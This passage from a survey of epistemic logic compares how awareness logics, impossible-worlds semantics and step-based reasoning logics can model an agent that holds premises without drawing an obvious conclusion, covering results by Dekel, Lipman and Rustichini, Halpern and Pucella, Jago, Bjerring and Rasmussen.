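Schipper explains that economists adopted atom-generated awareness to describe agents who lack a concept but otherwise make no mistakes in processing information. In his main example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other knows about. Economists want to know whether two such people would trade.

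Contracts raise similar questions. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know, because the possibility has never occurred to him.

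Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini turned this observation into a definition in 1994. An agent is aware of φ if it knows φ, or knows that it does not know φ:

Aφ ↔ (Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ)

In standard models of knowledge, an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ, a principle called negative introspection. By the definition of awareness, the agent is then aware of everything. Several economists therefore tried models in which negative introspection fails.

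Dekel and colleagues illustrate the attempt with a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man had broken in during the night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. The night was silent, so there was no intruder. Watson infers nothing from the silence and still considers all three states possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he cannot rule out the state in which the dog barks and he knows there was a human intruder. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, he is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

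But the model also makes Watson aware of his own unawareness. He is unaware of a human intruder only in the silent state, and he does not know in any state that he is in the silent one. So he does not know that he is unaware of a human intruder. Because this is true in every state, he knows that he does not know it, which by the definition makes him aware of being unaware of a human intruder.

### The impossibility result

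Dekel and colleagues show that the problem is general. They start with a set Ω of states and treat each event as the set of states in which it occurs. For an event X, K(X) is the set of states in which the agent knows X, and U(X) is the set of states in which it is unaware of X. ¬X is the set of states not in X, so ¬K(X) is the event that the agent does not know X. The first version of the result uses four conditions.

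| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(X) ⊆ ¬K(X) ∩ ¬K¬K(X) | An agent unaware of X does not know X, and does not know that it does not know X. |
| KU introspection | KU(X) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of X. |
| AU introspection | U(X) ⊆ UU(X) | An agent unaware of X is also unaware of being unaware of X. |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows the event that occurs in every state. |

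No agent that meets all four is ever unaware of anything:

1. Suppose that in some state s the agent is unaware of X. By AU introspection, it is also unaware in s of the event U(X).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(X), the agent does not know in s that it does not know U(X).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which the agent knows U(X). The event that it does not know U(X) therefore occurs in every state, and so is Ω.
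4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that the agent does not know Ω in s. This contradicts necessitation, so there is no such state s.

Giving up necessitation helps little if knowledge is monotonic, meaning that an agent that knows X also knows any event Y that X implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that knows some event also knows Ω. By the first three steps, an agent that is unaware of something does not know Ω, so it knows nothing.

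Dekel and colleagues then replace both with the weaker principle that an agent aware of a proposition knows some obvious tautology about it, such as "φ implies φ". In a standard model, every tautology corresponds to the same event, Ω. An agent that is unaware of one thing does not know Ω. By the weaker principle, it is therefore aware of nothing, and by plausibility it knows nothing.

They trace the result to two assumptions of standard models. One is that every state is a real possibility, in which each proposition is either true or false. The other, event sufficiency, is that an agent treats two propositions alike if they are true in the same states. Schipper points out that awareness logic avoids the result by dropping event sufficiency, because an awareness set can contain one of two sentences that are true in the same states and omit the other. The test example also requires dropping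 event sufficiency, because g and f are true in the same states of the one-world model above, and an agent that explicitly believed g would otherwise also explicitly believe f.

Other economists drop the first assumption. They let an agent's picture of a state be less complete than the modeller's, so a proposition the agent is unaware of is neither true nor false in that picture. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, generalize the standard model to allow non-trivial unawareness among several agents, and their model satisfies all the conditions on unawareness proposed up to then. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defends another model against the 1998 result. Both models describe an agent that lacks a concept, whereas the agent in the test example has to understand f well enough to believe g→f.

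### Whether an unaware agent refrains

An agent that is unaware of f does not infer f, but it would be strange to say that it refrains from inferring it. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor, fifty years before they wrote, who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She never diagnosed it, but she was not refraining from doing so. To refrain from an inference, an agent must have access to the premises and be able to recognize the step it is not to take. Under atom-generated awareness, the agent meets neither condition, because it does not explicitly believe g→f and cannot know that f is what it lacks. Any refraining was done by the designer, who left f out of the vocabulary.

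Schipper finds the notion of implicit knowledge hard to interpret, which is a problem for the reply that the agent still holds the missing premises implicitly. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. Defining implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware doesn't help, because becoming aware might change its state of mind in other ways. Schipper allows that the objection may be weaker for other kinds of awareness, where implicit knowledge can be partly present in the mind.

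The designer also cannot explain the restriction to the agent. Schipper observes that if the buyer in his example saw the model of her unawareness, she would presumably learn about the lawsuit. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, therefore hold that awareness structures are best read from an outside modeller's standpoint. An instruction not to infer f would have the same effect as showing the buyer the model, because it has to mention f.

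An arbitrary list allows more self-knowledge. Suppose the awareness set in the one-world model also contains ¬Ef, the sentence that the agent does not explicitly believe f. This sentence is true at w, so the agent explicitly believes it. The agent then knows which conclusion it lacks, although f is still not in the set. However, the set must not contain If, the sentence that the agent implicitly knows f. When implicit knowledge is always true, this sentence entails f, and an agent that knew that f followed from its knowledge would effectively have the conclusion.

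Even this agent does not refrain in the full sense. The logic represents only the beliefs the agent ends up with, not its reasoning steps. An agent that recognizes the step to f and declines to take it therefore has the same description as one that cannot take it.

### Knowing that something is missing

People often know that there are things they have not thought of. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of relevant facts that he is not aware of, but he cannot name one, because he would have to be aware of it to name it. Halpern and Rêgo extend awareness logic to describe such cases.

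They add variables that stand for sentences, and quantifiers over them. The sentence ∀xφ is true at a world if φ is true there whichever sentence replaces x, and ∃xφ is true if φ is true for at least one replacement. The replacements cannot themselves contain quantifiers. Otherwise the truth of ∀x x, "every sentence is true", would depend on the truth of ∀x x itself. An agent that satisfies

E(∃x ¬Ax)

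explicitly knows that there is a sentence it is unaware of. This is weaker than ∃x E(¬Ax), which requires some particular sentence that the agent knows it is unaware of. Atom-generated awareness excludes the second but allows the first.

In one of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, an investor and a broker both know that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. Only the broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's awareness set contains the sentence about the index and the sentence "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". Both are true, so he explicitly knows both. This gives him a reason to let the broker manage his money, even though he has no idea what that something is.

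In Halpern and Rêgo's original logic, an agent could never be unsure whether it was aware of everything. All worlds shared one language, and the agent's awareness set was the same at every world it considered possible, so it was aware of every sentence either at all of these worlds or at none of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixes this flaw by letting different worlds have different languages. An agent can then consider possible one world where its vocabulary covers the whole language and another where it does not. The added expressive power makes validity harder to compute. In the original quantified logic, a program can list all the valid sentences, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it is valid.

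The reader of the novel may know that the clues settle who did it without having worked out the answer. The nearest sentence in this logic is E(∃x(Ix∧¬Ex)), which means that the agent knows its information implies something it does not explicitly believe. This is true of an agent that has every concept in the test example except f. But the agent learns very little from it, because the agent also does not explicitly believe the logical truth f∨¬f, and that alone makes the sentence true. So the agent can know that something is missing without knowing whether it matters.

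### What the list leaves unexplained

An awareness set, like a belief base, is only a list, so anyone who writes one that passes the test must already have decided that g belongs in it and f does not. Schipper describes Konolige's *What Awareness Isn't* (1986) as an early criticism of the reliance on sets of sentences. Huang and Kwast, in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*, report that Konolige distinguished two ways an agent could use an awareness set in reasoning. The agent could compute all the consequences of its beliefs and discard those outside the set, or it could avoid every line of reasoning that requires a sentence outside the set.

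The two procedures give the same result for the eleven sentences of the test example, because the agent can derive each permitted sentence using only sentences in the set. The results differ when a listed sentence depends on an unlisted one. Suppose the novel reader also believes f→h, where h is "the nephew is innocent", and the awareness set contains f→h and h but not f. An agent that avoids f never infers h, whereas an agent that computes everything before filtering derives f, uses it to infer h, and then discards f.

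The definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness matches the second agent. The agent implicitly believes h and is aware of it, so it explicitly believes h. But it could have reached h only through f. It therefore benefits from the forbidden conclusion without explicitly believing it, and could bet on the nephew's innocence. To prevent this, the designer would have to find every sentence that depends on f and remove it by hand.

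*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) addresses this fault with an example from a geometry exam. Two students must say whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The solution first shows that two sides of a triangle are equal, so the angles opposite them are equal. It then uses the exterior-angle rule to show that these two angles add up to 60 degrees. One student has all the necessary facts in mind. The other is not thinking of the exterior-angle rule, so she never finds the sum and cannot answer. Yet she implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, and she is aware of that sentence because it is in the question, so in Fagin and Halpern's logic she explicitly knows it.

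Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to assume that an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in sentences it is unaware of. The agent explicitly knows φ only if it is aware of φ and φ is true at every world it can reach through a series of steps, each leading to a world that it cannot tell apart from the current one or that its information there does not rule out. Explicit knowledge still implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but an agent can now have both without having explicit knowledge.

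Three worlds are enough to show how this handles the nephew example. Everything is true at w, only f is false at v, and only f and h are false at u. The agent is unaware of f. At w, the agent's information rules out v and u. At v, it doesn't rule out u, because when f is false, nothing settles whether the nephew is innocent.

1. The worlds w and v differ only in f, so they look the same to the agent.
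2. From v, the agent can reach u.
3. Since h is false at u, the agent does not explicitly know h at w.

The agent keeps c, d and g, which are true at all three worlds. It loses f and the conclusion that depended on f, without anyone having to remove h from a list. But Kubono and Tojo's awareness is atom-generated, so the agent again loses the premises g→f and (c∧d)→f, which contain f.

### Deriving awareness from beliefs

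Giordani objects to the definition of explicit belief itself. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be aware of a sentence and trying to find out whether it follows from them. If it does, then by the definition they already explicitly believe the sentence, even though they are still unsure whether it is true. Giordani also gives the case of Gottlob Frege, who believed his Basic Law V until it turned out to lead to a contradiction. In an awareness logic that rules out contradictory implicit beliefs, Frege could never have believed it.

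His other objection concerns implicit belief, which is meant to be whatever follows from explicit belief. In an awareness structure, the accessibility relation fixes the implicit beliefs, whether or not they follow from the explicit ones. In the test example, an agent without the concept f explicitly believes five premises that do not imply f, but it still implicitly believes f.

Both objections disappear if the logic takes explicit belief as primitive. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song start from Lorini's belief bases, where the stored sentences are the agent's explicit beliefs. They also define awareness in terms of the base, so an agent is aware of φ if every atom in φ occurs somewhere in the base. The agent can be aware of an atom without having an opinion about it. For example, a base that contains p∨¬p is enough to make the agent aware of p.

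In the test example, suppose the base contains the seven premises and the four permitted sentences. The agent is then aware of f, because f occurs in g→f, but does not explicitly believe f. This fits the novel reader, who understands the question she has not answered, much better than the awareness set that contained g→f but not f. Lorini and Song also prove that testing whether a sentence of their logic is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. A program can always run this test with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may take a very long time in the worst case.

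This definition explains where awareness comes from, but the awareness requirement no longer rules out any beliefs. If the base contains g→f, the agent is already aware of f, so it fails to believe f only when f is not in the base.

Giordani's own semantics also treats explicit belief as a set of stored sentences, which he calls the positive database. A special sentence, **b**, stands for the content of the whole database, and the agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every world where **b** is true. He requires the agent to explicitly believe **b**, which creates a new problem in the test example. The sentence **b** is true only at worlds where all seven premises are true, and f is true at all of those worlds. The agent therefore explicitly believes a single sentence that entails f, even though f is not in its database.

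## Impossible worlds, and why being able to model any belief set proves little

Awareness logic keeps the ordinary possible worlds and filters the agent's beliefs afterwards. Impossible-worlds semantics instead adds worlds where the laws of logic may fail. The agent still believes whatever is true at all the worlds accessible to it, as in the standard theory, so it can fail to believe a consequence of its beliefs if that consequence is not true at one of those worlds.

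### From Hintikka's urns to arbitrary worlds

Jago sets out the problem in Hintikka's 1975 paper as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to it.
2. Some agents know a sentence without knowing everything it implies.
3. A sentence is logically true if and only if it is true at every possible world.
4. Every accessible world is logically possible.

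Hintikka gives up the fourth. People cannot trace every consequence of what they know, so they have to take seriously some options that look possible but contain hidden contradictions.

He wanted to allow only contradictions too subtle for a competent reasoner to notice, so he used the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala. In these models, one evaluates a sentence with nested quantifiers by drawing individuals from an urn, once for each level of nesting. In an ordinary world every individual is available at every draw, but in a changing urn some may be missing at later draws, and someone who thinks only a few draws ahead will not notice.

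In an example adapted from Jago, there are only two people: Ann, who knows herself and Bob, and Bob, who knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws and is true because of Ann. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws and is false because Bob knows no one who knows Ann. But if Ann disappears from the urn before the third draw, the last "everyone" covers only Bob, whom both of them know, so the sentence comes out true. A reasoner who considers only two draws cannot tell this urn from the ordinary world, and so need not know that the longer sentence is false.

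Urn models do not help with the test example, which has no quantifiers. As Jago points out, propositional logic holds in every urn, so the agent still believes every propositional consequence of its beliefs, including f. He also doubts that the number of draws measures competence. A mathematician who proves one theorem with n nested quantifiers would have to be competent at n draws, and would then know every consequence of her knowledge that has n or fewer nested quantifiers, even if it is unrelated to her theorem.

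In 1982 Rantala proposed a more general semantics. In the version that Halpern and Pucella use, a model has a set W of possible worlds and a set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. W′ may include worlds outside W, which are called impossible worlds. Any set of sentences can be true at an impossible world. A sentence is valid if it is true at all the possible worlds in every model, so impossible worlds affect what agents believe but not which ordinary sentences are logical truths.

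### A model of the test example

Let u be an impossible world where exactly eleven sentences are true: the seven premises and c, d, g and c∧d. If u is the only accessible world, the agent explicitly believes these eleven sentences and nothing else. It believes g and g→f but not f, because f is not true at u.

Modelling implicit belief requires a second accessible world. Let w be the ordinary world where all six atomic sentences are true. Adding w doesn't change the explicit beliefs, because all eleven sentences are also true at w. If implicit belief is truth at all accessible worlds that are logically possible, only w counts, and the agent implicitly believes f. The model therefore meets all three conditions of the test. The agent also doesn't explicitly believe ¬¬f, f∧a or c→f, because none of them is true at u.

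If we also add "the agent does not believe f" to the list for u, the agent can know that it does not believe f. Halpern and Pucella similarly suggest that someone who cannot tell whether a number is prime knows that she does not know, so the sentence reporting her ignorance should also be true at the impossible worlds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) collects several definitions of an impossible world. The narrowest requires some sentence and its negation to both be true there. The world u is impossible only in the broader sense that a law of logic fails there, since g and g→f are true but f is not. It does not meet the narrowest definition, because all eleven sentences could be true together.

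The philosopher Max Cresswell proposed that the logical signs have different meanings at these worlds, so nothing impossible happens there. That would make the model of the test example fail, because if the arrow in g→f means something else at u, the sentence true at u is not the premise the agent is supposed to believe. Cresswell himself remarked that calling birds "pigs" does not show how pigs could fly. Jago adds that first-year students can recognize a nonstandard use of a logical sign from its truth table, so they could rule out all such worlds and would know every tautology, which they do not.

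### Worlds that follow no rules

Jago describes worlds that obey no rule of inference at all, which the philosopher Graham Priest calls open worlds. Any set of sentences is the set of truths at some open world. This freedom makes the test easy to pass, but it also makes the worlds redundant, as Jago shows:

1. Collect the sentences that are true at every world accessible to the agent. These are the agent's beliefs.
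2. Since any set of sentences will do, there is an open world where exactly these sentences are true.
3. Make that world the only accessible one. The agent's beliefs do not change.
4. The remaining world does nothing except supply a list of sentences, so the list can replace it.

The model of the test example is thus another way of writing the belief base from the first section. We could remove c from the list for u, keep g, and get an equally good model, this time of an agent that has the result of an inference but not its premise.

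Bjerring makes a similar complaint in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* about a space that contains every set of sentences as a world. Such a space suits agents that make no inferences, however obvious, and can believe any contradiction. A smaller collection of worlds inside this space might describe a competent agent, but the theory would then have to specify which worlds belong to it.

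Jago does see a use for a large set of open worlds. In a model that links each world to those reachable from it by one step of reasoning, a world can be open for an agent who runs out of resources before reaching a contradiction. Whether a world is open then depends on the reasoning steps, which a set of worlds alone does not represent.

### Worlds that follow a weaker logic

A compromise is to let worlds break some laws of logic but not all. Levesque based explicit belief on first-degree entailment, a logic in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. He intended his logic to be more practical for computation than the standard theory. Jago gives the truth conditions for worlds of this kind:

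- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- φ∧ψ is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- φ→ψ means ¬φ∨ψ, so it is true if φ is false or ψ is true.

Modus ponens can fail because φ may be both true and false. Its falsity is enough to make φ→ψ true, whatever ψ is.

This gives another model of the test example. Let v be a world where a, b and d are true and not false, c and g are both true and false, and f is false and not true. All seven premises are true at v. In particular, g→f is true because g is false, and (c∧d)→f is true because c is false. The four permitted sentences are also true at v, but f is not. An agent with w and v accessible therefore believes all eleven sentences but not f. It does not believe ¬f either, because ¬f is not true at w.

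However, the logic does not ensure that the agent believes the permitted sentences. All seven premises are true in a world where b and d are only true, a is both true and false, and c, g and f are only false. An agent can therefore hold all seven, consider this world possible, and believe none of c, g and c∧d. First-degree entailment makes modus ponens unreliable everywhere, not just at the last step, so the designer has to choose worlds where it happens to work.

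The agent also gets something too close to f. At every accessible world where g and g→f are true, either f is true or g is both true and false. The agent therefore has to believe

f ∨ (g∧¬g)

which in classical logic is equivalent to f. In the novel, the reader would believe that either the gardener is the murderer or he both lied about his evening and did not. Jago finds it highly plausible that most people would infer the first part from such a sentence. No choice of worlds avoids this, so every model of this kind fails the stricter version of the third condition.

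The agent is still omniscient in another way, because it believes every consequence of its beliefs in the weaker logic, however remote the consequence. If it believes φ, it also believes φ preceded by any even number of negation signs. Jago imagines a sentence with more of these signs than there are electrons in the universe, which nobody could write down, let alone believe. He adds that mathematicians have built theories on logics that tolerate contradictions, and nobody knows all the consequences of those theories either.

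### Bjerring's impossibility theorem

David Lewis wrote to Priest that he found himself reasoning about subtly impossible situations and rejecting those that led quickly to a blatant contradiction. He admitted that he did not understand the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities. Bjerring proves that one natural way of drawing it fails.

He treats worlds as sets of sentences. A world is impossible if its sentences cannot all be true together, and partial if it contains neither A nor ¬A for some sentence A. It is blatantly impossible if at most one application of an inference rule to its sentences produces a contradiction, that is, a pair A and ¬A. The theorem says that no space of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

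- (R1) At least one world is impossible.
- (R2) No world is partial.
- (R3) No world is blatantly impossible.

The proof takes an impossible world that is not partial and finds a blatant contradiction in it:

1. A set of sentences can be true together if it follows the truth tables. This means that it contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every A, and that it contains A→B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.
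2. The sentences of an impossible world cannot all be true together, so the world violates one of these two requirements.
3. If it violates the first, it contains both A and ¬A, because a world that is not partial cannot lack both. This is already a contradiction.
4. Otherwise it violates the second. One possibility is that it contains A→B and A but lacks B. It then contains ¬B, and one application of modus ponens gives B.
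5. The other possibility is that it lacks A→B although it lacks A or contains B. It then contains ¬(A→B), together with ¬A or B. A single rule leads from ¬(A→B) to A and ¬B, one of which contradicts what the world contains.

However long the logical truth that fails at such a world, a world with no gaps settles every part of every sentence, so it must violate a truth table somewhere, and that local conflict is easy to find. Bjerring chose his rules so that each conflict takes at most one step to expose, but he notes that the theorem holds under any definition that counts these few small conflicts as blatant.

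Impossible worlds are the point of the approach, so a designer of selective non-inference must allow either partial worlds or blatantly impossible ones. The world u contains neither f nor ¬f, and since its sentences are consistent, Bjerring would call it partial but not impossible.

Bjerring regards partial worlds as the most promising option, but he expects them to face a similar problem. A reasoner can rule out a partial world by showing that something it leaves open is settled. The world u leaves f open although g and g→f settle it in one step, so a competent agent should rule out u as quickly as it would a contradiction. The novel reader has the concept of the gardener being the murderer, so one could not defend u by replying that agents cannot reason about gaps that reflect missing concepts.

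The other option is to give up R3. If a world has no gaps and f is not true there, then ¬f is true, so if g and g→f are also true, the world is one inference away from a contradiction. That would be a serious defect in a model of an ordinary reasoner with limited resources, but we should expect it in a model of selective non-inference, because the missing inference is an obvious one.

What matters is whether the designer can confine the failure. Suppose that the arrow is a basic sign of the language, and let t be a world where f is false and the other five atomic sentences are true. Stipulate that g→f and (c∧d)→f are also true at t. Every other compound sentence gets its truth value from its parts in the usual way. If w and t are the accessible worlds, the agent has a well-defined competence:

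- It believes the seven premises and the four permitted sentences, and its beliefs are closed under adjunction.
- Its beliefs are closed under every application of modus ponens except those that use g→f or (c∧d)→f as the conditional. At t, as at w, every other true conditional with a true antecedent has a true consequent.
- It believes everything its premises imply about a, b, c, d and g, because sentences built from these atoms have the same truth value at t as at w.
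- It does not believe f, ¬¬f, f∧a or c→f, which are all false at t. Nor can it believe both f∨k and f∨¬k, since one of them is false at t whether k is true or not.

This is more than a list, because two stipulations and the ordinary truth tables determine infinitely many beliefs. It also handles the nephew case better than a filter does, because nobody has to delete h, "the nephew is innocent", by hand. If we add the premise f→h and let the agent consider two copies of t, one with h true and one with h false, the premise is true at both because f is false. The agent therefore believes the premise but does not reach h, which is false at one of the copies.

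The drawback is that the agent believes the two stipulated premises but can use each only as a whole, without reasoning from its parts. If it also believed (g→f)→k, it could infer k. But it does not believe ¬f→¬g, which is equivalent to g→f, or the logical truth (g∧(g→f))→f. The model is also fragile. Suppose the agent learns d→f and, in the usual way, discards the worlds where this is false. This removes t and leaves only w, so the agent immediately believes f. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a stipulation for every new premise that leads to f.

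### Four kinds of model, one result

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three other approaches. Syntactic models list what the agent knows, awareness models filter implicit knowledge, and algorithmic models count a sentence as known if a given program outputs "Yes" for it. The paper's first theorem, which goes back to work by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi in the 1990s, shows that all four approaches can describe the same states of knowledge.

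Let F be any finite set of sentences, and let G be any consistent set of sentences about the world, with no mention of knowledge. Then each approach has a model with a world where every sentence in G is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F. The proof needs only one ordinary world, where G is true, and a different device for each approach:

| Approach | How to make F exactly what the agent knows |
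|---|---|
| Syntactic | Let the list of known sentences be F. |
| Awareness | Let no world be accessible, so that the agent implicitly knows every sentence, and let the awareness set be F. |
| Algorithmic | Let the program answer "Yes" to the sentences in F and to no others. |
| Impossible worlds | Let one impossible world be accessible, where exactly the sentences in F are true. |

With the eleven sentences as F, every approach passes the test. But F could as easily contain the premises and f but not c, or g∧d without g, or both g and ¬g. Some of these agents would be sensible and others absurd, but the proof is the same for all of them. A second theorem shows that no principle about knowledge itself is valid in any of the four approaches. Their valid sentences are just those of propositional logic, with each sentence of the form Kφ treated as an unanalysed atom.

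Having a model therefore shows only that one can describe selective non-inference without contradiction. It gives no reason to think that any way of reasoning would produce such an agent, or that the agent would still lack f after learning something new. Evidence for either claim has to come from constraints on the model, such as a rule that generates the list or a restriction on the impossible worlds.

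Halpern and Pucella sketch one way to generate impossible worlds. People usually describe the situations they consider possible loosely instead of listing them, so the description may cover some impossible ones. Halpern and Pucella therefore start with a loosely described set of worlds and apply a simple test that removes the clearly impossible ones. For example, someone who wonders which of k numbers are prime might start with all 2ᵏ combinations of answers. Only one combination is really possible, but a simple test cannot identify it. With more computation, she can apply a stronger test that removes more worlds.

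This explains ordinary ignorance of arithmetic well, but not why t survives. A test that removes worlds where a and a→c are true and c is false should also remove t, because the contradiction there is exactly as easy to find. To keep t, the test would have to make an exception for f or for the two premises that lead to it. More computation gradually removes the mistaken answers about primes but would not remove t.

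### When some accessible world must be possible

The equivalence of the four approaches depends on extreme models. The awareness model in the proof has no accessible worlds, and the impossible-worlds model has only one, which is impossible. Halpern and Pucella ask what happens if at least one accessible world must be logically possible.

If some accessible world must be possible, awareness models and impossible-worlds models can no longer represent every set of beliefs. Whatever the agent knows must be true at that world, so the agent can't know g, g→f and ¬f together. This rules out contradictory beliefs but not incomplete ones. The eleven sentences are all true at w, so the test example still has models of both kinds. An agent that knows g and g→f therefore can't believe ¬f, but it doesn't have to believe f.

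The two approaches now differ about self-knowledge. In an impossible-worlds model, an agent that knows that it knows f must also know f. If "the agent knows f" is true at every accessible world, it is true at the possible world among them, and by the truth condition for knowledge f is then true at all accessible worlds. An awareness model allows the agent to know that it knows f without knowing f, because its awareness set may contain "the agent knows f" but not f. If whatever the agent knows must be true, the difference disappears, because "the agent knows f" must then be true whenever the agent knows it.

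None of these restrictions makes the logic hard by the standards of the field. Testing whether a sentence has a model is NP-complete, as in propositional logic, even with probabilities added.

### Probability

Halpern and Pucella add probability by giving a weight to each world the agent considers possible, with the weights summing to 1. The probability of φ, written ℓ(φ), is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true.

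In an awareness model, ℓ assigns weight only to ordinary worlds. If the agent explicitly believes the premises of the test example, they are true at all accessible worlds, and so is f. Therefore ℓ(f) = 1, although the agent does not explicitly believe f. The awareness set filters beliefs but does not affect probabilities. This is harmless if ℓ measures objective chance. But if ℓ measures the agent's confidence, and so how it will act, the reader of the novel will bet on the gardener as readily as someone who has identified him.

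Leaving the sentence ℓ(f) = 1 out of the awareness set keeps the reader from explicitly believing that f is certain. But she cannot explicitly believe that f is uncertain either. A probability statement has the same truth value throughout any one of these models, so she can explicitly believe only true ones, and ℓ(f) < 1 is false. If someone asks how likely it is that the gardener did it, she may have no opinion, but she cannot sincerely say "fifty-fifty".

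Impossible worlds allow her to say it. Give w and t a weight of ½ each. The premises and g are true at both worlds and have probability 1, while f is true only at w and has probability ½. But the usual laws of probability do not allow these numbers together:

1. The sentence g→f is equivalent to ¬(g∧¬f). Since g→f has probability 1, g∧¬f has probability 0.
2. By additivity, ℓ(g∧f) + ℓ(g∧¬f) = ℓ(g). Since g has probability 1, so does g∧f.
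3. The sentence f is at least as probable as g∧f, so ℓ(f) = 1.

Any model that lowers the probability of f must therefore break one of the laws used here, but which one depends on the model. In the model with t, equivalent sentences can differ in probability, since g→f has probability 1 and ¬(g∧¬f) has probability ½. Halpern and Pucella treat g→f as an abbreviation for ¬(g∧¬f), so these can't differ. Under that definition, if negation still behaves normally, g∧¬f has probability 0 and additivity fails instead. With u in place of t, f has probability ½ and ¬f has probability 0, so their probabilities don't add up to 1. In general, impossible worlds leave only the requirement that each probability lie between 0 and 1.

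Breaking these laws can cost the agent money. Suppose the reader will buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a sentence is true, at a price of $100 times her probability for that sentence. A bookmaker sells her tickets on g and g→f for $100 each and buys one on f from her for $50, so she is down $150. If f is true, her two tickets pay at most $200, and she owes $100. If f is false, g and g→f cannot both be true, so she receives at most $100 and owes nothing. Either way she gets back at most $100, so she loses at least $50.

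## Limits on steps, effort and rules

Models that use awareness sets or collections of worlds specify what an agent believes at one moment, but not how it came to believe it. Rasmussen thinks this is why they make agents either omniscient or inept. An agent shows competence through the inferences it goes on to make, so a model of a competent but limited reasoner has to include the reasoning.

In some epistemic logics without deductive closure, each inference needs a rule and may take time or effort. An agent can therefore fail to reach a conclusion because it runs out of resources or lacks a rule. More resources do not make up for a missing rule. Rasmussen's example is an infinitely powerful chess computer that cannot determine whether White has a winning strategy, because it lacks one of the rules of chess.

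### From closed belief sets to courses of reasoning

Konolige's deduction model, as Rasmussen describes it, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences closed under a set of deduction rules. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent can apply them as often as possible without becoming logically omniscient. However, the model fails the test if the rules are general patterns of inference. With modus ponens and adjunction, the agent believes f. Without modus ponens, it can only join the premises into conjunctions and never reaches c. The model also cannot represent unfinished reasoning, because the beliefs are already closed under the rules, so an agent that lacks f is unable to infer it.

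Active logic, which Jennifer Drapkin and Donald Perlis first called step logic, adds the passage of time. Each step is one application of an inference rule. In the test example, the agent could believe c after one step, g after two and f after three. After the second step, it would believe g and g→f but not yet f, and nothing would stop it from inferring f at the third.

Ho Ngoc Duc's dynamic logic leaves out the individual steps. The formula ⟨F⟩φ means that φ is true after some course of reasoning. In place of the distribution axiom, Duc has

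Kφ ∧ K(φ→ψ) → ⟨F⟩Kψ

The agent does not automatically know ψ, but can come to know it. Likewise, if φ is a theorem, the agent can come to know it by thinking long enough. Duc gave axioms but no semantics, which Natasha Alechina and Thomas Ågotnes later supplied.

Rasmussen objects that these axioms give every agent modus ponens and a complete set of axioms for propositional logic, so they cannot describe an agent that has some rules and lacks others. In the test example, any agent that knows g and g→f satisfies ⟨F⟩Kf, which means it can come to know f even if it doesn't know f yet.

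Rasmussen's own logic has a separate operator for each rule, labelled with the effort needed to apply it, and a separate axiom that gives the agent the rule. He can therefore add or omit rules one at a time. The logic also records the order in which the agent applies them. For example, an agent that knows ¬¬φ and φ→ψ can come to know φ∧ψ by applying double negation elimination, then modus ponens, then adjunction.

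His operators distinguish what is true after *some* application of a rule from what is true after *every* application. Mary sees that it is raining and knows that if it rains she should wear a rain jacket. After some application of modus ponens, she knows that she should wear one. But she could have applied modus ponens to other beliefs instead, so this is not true after every application. The distinction matters for selective non-inference because f has to stay underived after every course of reasoning, not just some.

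Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, finds Rasmussen's logic more accurate than Duc's but warns that adding costs through axioms lets one modify the system at will. The costs in Rasmussen's logic are indeed only labels that record how much effort a course of reasoning would take, because the agent has no limited resource that reasoning uses up.

### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper provide a semantics by combining reasoning steps with impossible worlds. Their formula ⟨n⟩φ means that φ is true after some n steps of reasoning, and [n]φ that it is true after any n steps. An agent can also use fewer than n steps, or none. To find out whether ⟨n⟩Bq is true, where B stands for belief:

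1. Take each world accessible to the agent. An impossible world is a list of sentences, so extend the list with any sentences that follow from it by at most n applications of the rules in R. The result is another impossible world, called an n-expansion.
2. Leave possible worlds as they are, since they already contain everything that follows from their truths.
3. Choose one expansion for each accessible world. If some choice makes q true at all of them, ⟨n⟩Bq is true.

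Suppose two worlds are accessible: w, where all six atoms of the test example are true, and an impossible world s, where only the seven premises are true. The agent believes only the premises. One step can add c or d to s, two steps can add g, and three can add f. Since f is true at w, the agent satisfies ⟨3⟩Bf.

Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem is that step counts add up. If the agent can reach p₁ in m₁ steps, p₂ in m₂ steps and so on up to pₖ, and q follows from p₁, …, pₖ in n steps, then

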